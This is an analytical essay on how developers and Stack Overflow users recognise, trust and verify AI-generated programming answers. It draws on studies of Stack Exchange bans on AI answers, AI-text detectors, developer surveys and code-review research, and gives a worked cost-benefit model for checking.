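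Self-answers may also have affected consumers' acceptance share. Stack Overflow lets people answer their own questions and accept those answers, and Kim and colleagues don't report separating these from other answers. Consumers asked fewer questions after the release, so they had fewer chances to accept their own answers, and that alone could have lowered their share.

### Bans on other Stack Exchange sites

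Seventeen other sites in the Stack Exchange network had banned AI-generated answers by April 2023, and most of the network had not. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, used this difference to estimate what such a ban does. They matched 15 sites that had a ban with 85 similar sites that didn't, and calculated

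effect of ban = change on sites with a ban − change on sites without one

Changes that affected the whole network, such as ChatGPT's growing popularity, should cancel out. The comparison can still be wrong if the sites with bans were already following a different trend, but the researchers found little sign of that in the weeks just before the bans.

The number of answers per question didn't change, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The drop was concentrated on non-technical sites, on subjects such as the arts, culture and professional life, where it was 6.7 points, or about a third. These sites also received more questions. A second method, designed for bans that start on different dates, showed no clear effect across all sites but again showed a drop on the non-technical ones.

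On science and technology sites, the estimated change in quickly accepted answers was −0.7 points, with a 95 per cent range from about −4 to +2. Stack Overflow can't have been among the matched sites, because the busiest of them received about 525 questions a week, while Stack Overflow averaged about 17,000 a week over the two years that Kim and colleagues studied.

The drop on non-technical sites suggests that askers had been accepting some machine-written answers, or at least answers that people had written faster with a machine's help. Ma, He and colleagues also had two people grade ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions against the accepted ones. Quick acceptance fell by 5.1 points on sites where ChatGPT had done well and by a negligible 0.5 where it had done badly, as we would expect if askers had been accepting the machine's answers mainly when they were good.

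But machine answers seem to have been too few to explain the whole drop. The researchers ran a detector over 230,000 answers, and it flagged 3.6 per cent as AI-generated. Non-technical sites had roughly 1.3 answers per question, so even if every flagged answer had quickly solved a different question, removing them would have lowered the figure by about five points (0.036 × 1.3 ≈ 0.047), not 6.7. Either the detector missed many machine answers or the ban also changed how people behaved. There is some evidence that behaviour changed, since questions on these sites became longer and more subjective after the bans, and so took more work to answer.

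The 3.6 per cent is itself uncertain, because detectors make mistakes in both directions:

share flagged = share by AI × detection rate + share by people × false-alarm rate

If a detector catches 90 per cent of machine answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones, a flagged share of 3.6 per cent means that machines wrote only about 1.8 per cent of the answers. People wrote more than half of the flagged answers. Flagged answers became rarer on sites with a ban, which suggests that the detector was detecting some machine-written answers. But moderators there also used detectors, so they may have removed some of the same human answers by mistake.

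### Can moderators recognise a machine's answer?

Ma, Chen and colleagues built a detector for Stack Overflow. It has ChatGPT answer a question, then measures how closely the posted answer resembles ChatGPT's. They tested it on 600 human answers and 600 from ChatGPT. We calculate from their results that it missed 3 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the human ones. GPTZero, a general detector, missed 25 per cent and wrongly flagged about 14 per cent.

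They then ran their tool on 50,000 real answers posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, and it flagged 146. That is surprisingly few, because a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent would have produced over 600 wrong flags even if people had written every answer. The tool evidently behaved differently on ordinary answers than on the test set, where all the human answers were popular ones by high-reputation users, so we can't assume it still caught 97 per cent of machine-written answers.

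The researchers picked 50 of the flagged answers and proposed an edit to each, replacing the whole text with a note that the answer was AI-generated and might be misleading. Reviewers on the site approved 47 of the edits, and those answers were gone soon afterwards. Of the three answers whose edits were rejected, two were very short and the third was mostly code.

The 94 per cent approval rate doesn't show that moderators can recognise machine answers, because the researchers had already told them what to think. Ma, Chen and colleagues should have mixed in some edits making the same claim about answers that were certainly human. If reviewers had approved most of those too, their approval would have meant very little. (The site's volunteers might reasonably have objected to researchers blanking good answers, but the researchers could have asked them for a verdict without proposing an edit.)

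If the 47 answers did come from ChatGPT, they are better evidence of how often people miss such answers, because nobody had removed them before the researchers intervened. Moderators also have a harder job than the Purdue participants whom Kabir and colleagues asked to identify the machine's answer. Those participants compared two answers and knew that a machine had written one of them. A moderator usually has to judge an answer without such a comparison, on a site where people write most of the answers.

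### What an asker's decision adds

Askers can try an answer before accepting it, so they can catch mistakes that a rater who only reads it would miss. If most of a chatbot's errors are of this kind, its answers should do worse with askers than with raters in a laboratory preference test.

But askers may also accept the first answer that gets the program running. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that faster answers were more likely to be accepted regardless of quality, and chatbots answer very quickly. The acceptance mark also records only the asker's decision, and some askers never return to make one.

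None of these studies measured how often askers accepted answers known to come from ChatGPT. Stack Overflow could measure this from its records of the answers that moderators deleted under the ban. It could calculate how often askers had accepted those answers before deletion, and compare that rate with the rate for human answers of the same age to similar questions. This would miss the machine answers that nobody recognised, which may have been the best ones.

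## How working developers say they trust and check answers

Developers who ask a chatbot know that a machine wrote the answer, while people who ask on Stack Overflow often can't tell. Asking a chatbot is now common. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 per cent of respondents look for answers by searching online and 70 per cent by asking an AI agent. For specific answers, 72 per cent go to the people they work with.

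### The trust question and its answers

Stack Overflow's survey (2026) received 30,903 responses. To measure use, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73 per cent use them daily. A separate question, about how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow", received 14,304 answers.

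| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" to get 87 per cent, and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent in 2025. But the 2025 question was about whether people trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46 per cent distrusted it and 33 per cent trusted it, including 3 per cent who trusted it highly. (Stack Overflow has also put trust in 2025 at 29 per cent, presumably for a different group of respondents.)

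A developer who thinks AI output is often wrong and runs everything before she uses it would probably have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 she would naturally answer that she trusts it when she can easily verify it, so she would count towards the 87 per cent without having changed her mind or her habits. Nearly half of the respondents gave that answer, so the new wording could account for most of the increase. Only 23 per cent said they trust AI for "many tasks", whether or not they included important decisions.

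The respondents also chose to take part. Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so developers who stopped visiting the site once they had a chatbot are less likely to have seen the survey. Few people who answered the trust question can have been non-users, since only 74 chose the last option in the table.

In a separate question, 93 per cent said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. The survey's website presents citations as the way users verify AI answers, but people who want sources may not open them. Only 16 per cent said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, down from the year before.

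### What reviewers want from an AI-written change

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is added. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written ones.

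Respondents answered matched questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests from their own experience, without being shown any examples. Initial trust in the correctness of AI-written code was lower than for human-written code among 65 per cent of respondents, equal among 24 per cent and higher among 11 per cent. The typical drop was one point on a five-point scale, and it had no clear link to years of experience in developing software or reviewing code.

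| Reviewers who say they | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 53% | 16% |
| Start with low or very low trust | 7% | 40% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
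| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11% | 21% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 71% | 50% |

Reviewers therefore use tests more for AI-written code but are less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve a change. This makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests. For example, if it wrongly assumes that a discount applies before tax and writes both the code and a test on that assumption, the test will pass even though the bill is wrong.

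Reviewers also wanted to know who would be responsible for the change. For AI-written changes, 36 per cent said they would most like to start with a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited, compared with 12 per cent for human-written changes. Another 34 per cent chose a statement from someone that they could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16 per cent for human-written changes. Reviewers were no more likely to choose a maintainer's name alone for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

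The 65 per cent is an imperfect measure of prejudice. For a human-written change, 78 per cent of reviewers said the author's track record influenced their trust, so many were probably comparing a colleague they knew with an unfamiliar machine. Asking about the two kinds of change one after the other also encourages people to find a difference. Although 61 per cent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, they ticked about as many ways of checking difficult logic for each kind (2.9 on average for AI-written code and 3.0 for human-written).

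Experiments with real code have found smaller effects. The label made no detectable difference to the ratings of 447 Microsoft engineers. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect there either, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

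### Checking an answer, step by step

In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about how they check such code. The paper has no findings yet, but it lists methods from earlier research on GitHub Copilot users, who examined the code, ran it, looked up documentation, relied on editor tools that flag some mistakes automatically, or simply recognised a familiar pattern.

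Each method catches different mistakes. In an invented example, a developer needs to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order, and a chatbot recommends `list(set(items))`, which doesn't guarantee their order.

She starts by reading the answer to see whether it makes sense. This takes seconds and is enough to reject an answer to a different question. It can also expose strange or impossible errors like those some Purdue participants noticed, though logical explanations misled more of them. The Python answer also reads well, so to catch its fault at this stage she would have to reread her question and check which part of the code keeps the order.

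Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and carry out commands over many steps. When reviewing the code, 63 per cent said they compared it with the requirements, and 56 per cent said they inspected a line-by-line display of the changes.

Next, she can search the documentation. Python's manual describes a set as an unordered collection, so she can find the answer in a minute if she thinks to look up something so familiar. Participants in the Purdue study could also consult documentation, and they still missed 39 per cent of the errors.

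Running code is the quickest way to catch errors that make it crash. For *Beyond Code Generation* (2024), Khojah, who also led the later eye-tracking study of labelled code, Mohamad and colleagues collected the ChatGPT conversations of 24 engineers at ten European organisations over one working week in 2023. In one conversation, an engineer asks for a fix and then has to tell ChatGPT that the function it called doesn't exist. The faulty Python line, however, runs without an error and gives the right result on the list 1, 2, 2, 3.

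Testing edge cases means trying inputs chosen to break the code. In standard Python, the list 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3, which makes the fault obvious, but someone who hasn't considered the order has no reason to try that list. Kaufman's participants mostly worked through a breaking example only after they became suspicious. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38 per cent relied on automated tests, which can include awkward cases that someone thought of earlier.

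Finally, she can ask a colleague. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, three in four developers said they would ask a person for help if they didn't trust an AI answer, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Only 21 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code. The two figures are compatible because the first applies only to answers that developers already distrust. A colleague may know that the order matters because another part of the program depends on it, which she wouldn't learn from the manual or a quick test.

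In the study by Khojah and colleagues, engineers new to ChatGPT often also tested the chatbot itself by starting with questions whose answers they already knew. This gives a rough idea of how often to expect a mistake, though it doesn't verify any later answer.

### How long checking takes

There are few measured times for checking, and most come from experiments.

| Study | What people checked | Time |
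|---|---|---|
| Purdue | Two answers to one question, including rating them | 4.3 minutes per pair |
| Kaufman | One wrong assertion about a short function | 97 seconds if accepted, 123 if caught |
| Gao | A proposed code change, with an AI's verdict | 148 to 166 seconds |
| Wen | A Python program, with the option of running it | 9.0 to 9.3 minutes, limit 10 |

(The Purdue figure is 12 people × 20 minutes / 56 pairs.) The researchers set the tasks and limits, so these times don't show how long a developer spends on an answer at work. They do suggest that even a small piece of code takes a minute or two to judge by reading.

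Wu and colleagues cite research on programming in general in which Copilot users spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. In another study they cite, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Both studies used older tools, but the second is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because it shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

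Claims about usual practice are much easier to find. Rahman and colleagues had reviewers rank eight activities by how much time they take. Running code moved up from an average rank of about 6 for human-written changes to 5 for AI-written ones. As the researchers point out, these rankings don't show how many minutes reviewers spend, because a reviewer who spends half as long on everything would give the same ranking. Khojah and colleagues report that some engineers carefully checked ChatGPT's suggestions, but not how long the checks took.

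Agents produce so much code that reviewing it becomes a problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' output, and 59 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. Yet 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an answer depends on the cost of the check, the chance of an error and the harm that a missed error would do. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, *H* the time lost if the error slips through, and *c* the time the check takes, then

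average time saved by checking = *e* × *d* × *H* − *c*

Suppose that 4 per cent of a model's code snippets are wrong, that a two-minute test catches 80 per cent of the errors, and that an error found later takes 240 minutes to debug. The test saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × 240 ≈ 7.7 minutes of debugging per snippet, so it is well worth running. It remains worthwhile as long as the error rate is above about 1 per cent (2 / (0.8 × 240)).

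Once the snippet has passed the test, the chance that it is wrong falls to

(0.04 × 0.2) / (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96) ≈ 0.8%

Suppose ten minutes with the documentation would catch 90 per cent of the remaining errors. This would save only 0.0083 × 0.9 × 240 ≈ 1.8 minutes on average, so a sensible developer would stop after the test. If the snippet handled payments and a missed error wasted 40 hours, the same ten minutes would save about 18 minutes on average, and she should check the documentation too.

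A design recommendation is harder to check. If a chatbot advises a team to split its program into several services that run separately, the team has nothing to run until someone builds it, and building both versions would take months. The advice may also suit a team of fifty but not a team of four. The trouble may not appear for a year, and even then nobody will know how the other design would have turned out.

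| | Code snippet | Design recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 4% | 10% |
| Check | Two-minute test | One hour with a colleague |
| Cost of check | 2 minutes | 2 hours (two people) |
| Errors caught | 80% | 30% |
| Cost of a missed error | 4 hours | 120 hours |
| Loss avoided on average | 7.7 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Chance of error after passing | 0.8% | 7% |

The hour with a colleague is worthwhile, but most of the risk remains. All these numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the time wasted when a good answer wrongly fails a check. Still, the contrast in the last row should hold for any realistic figures, because so few design mistakes show up in a conversation.

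People may trust advice more because it is hard to check. In a study by Khojah and colleagues, engineers who had ChatGPT generate things such as code tended to trust it less than those who used it to brainstorm or modify existing work. The researchers suggest that mistakes in generated work are easy to see, for example when code doesn't compile. Engineers who used ChatGPT to learn about a topic mostly trusted it a lot and didn't mind the lack of sources. The engineers sought guidance in 62 per cent of their conversations and a finished product in only 32 per cent.

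The formula also helps to explain why people check less than they should. A developer doesn't know *e* and may guess it from a run of good answers. The harm often falls on somebody else, such as the colleague who repairs the program next year, so the developer's own *H* is smaller than the real one. Under a deadline, every minute of *c* matters more to her. Määttä and colleagues argue that such pressure gives professionals an incentive to rely on generated code without evaluating it carefully.

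### Why people use tools they say they distrust

In the 2025 survey, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools than trusted it, yet most used them. This makes sense if they distrust the tools in general but can check particular answers quickly. A tool that is wrong one time in five is still useful if checking an answer takes ten seconds. ADTmag reports that 66 per cent of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", a complaint that comes from using the tools and noticing some of the mistakes.

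The best support for this reading is the 48 per cent who said in 2026 that they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. The way developers use AI also fits. Among those who develop with it, 67 per cent use it to generate code in areas they know well, where checking is easiest, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake does the most harm. In 2023, some of the engineers in Khojah and colleagues' study who had little trust in ChatGPT still used it as a starting point and checked its answers, while others stopped using it for work.

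People can also come to trust an assistant more and still feel the need to check its work. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025), 71 computing students used Copilot to add a feature to a large program over ten days. Their trust rose on average, but afterwards they stressed that it takes a competent programmer to verify or correct Copilot's work.

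Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, though, and developers may overstate how much they check. Wu and colleagues found that 52 per cent of agent users said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a risky command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure was 67 per cent among the other users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

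This shows that developers who check code carefully don't always check an agent's other actions as carefully. It doesn't show that the respondents exaggerated their code review, since they admitted to the careless approvals in the same survey. Respondents also needed only one of seven lax habits to be counted. For each kind of action, 21 to 36 per cent often approved it without close review.

Developers' behaviour gives more reason to doubt that they check answers carefully. Repository studies cited by Rahman and colleagues report that many agent-written pull requests get no human review, although some of these may be too minor to need it. Kaufman's programmers confidently accepted about half of the wrong assertions, so even developers who honestly report checking carefully may miss many errors.

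I think developers use chatbot answers mostly because they are quick to check, since so much code either runs or doesn't. Developers are more likely to overstate how much they do slower checks, such as reading every line of a large change, which most agent users say they can't keep up with. To measure this, researchers would have to compare developers' survey answers with records of what those same developers ran, opened and changed after each AI answer. Khojah and colleagues collected whole conversations, but these don't show what engineers did outside the chat. An engineer who wrote nothing more after an answer may have tested it thoroughly or pasted it straight in.
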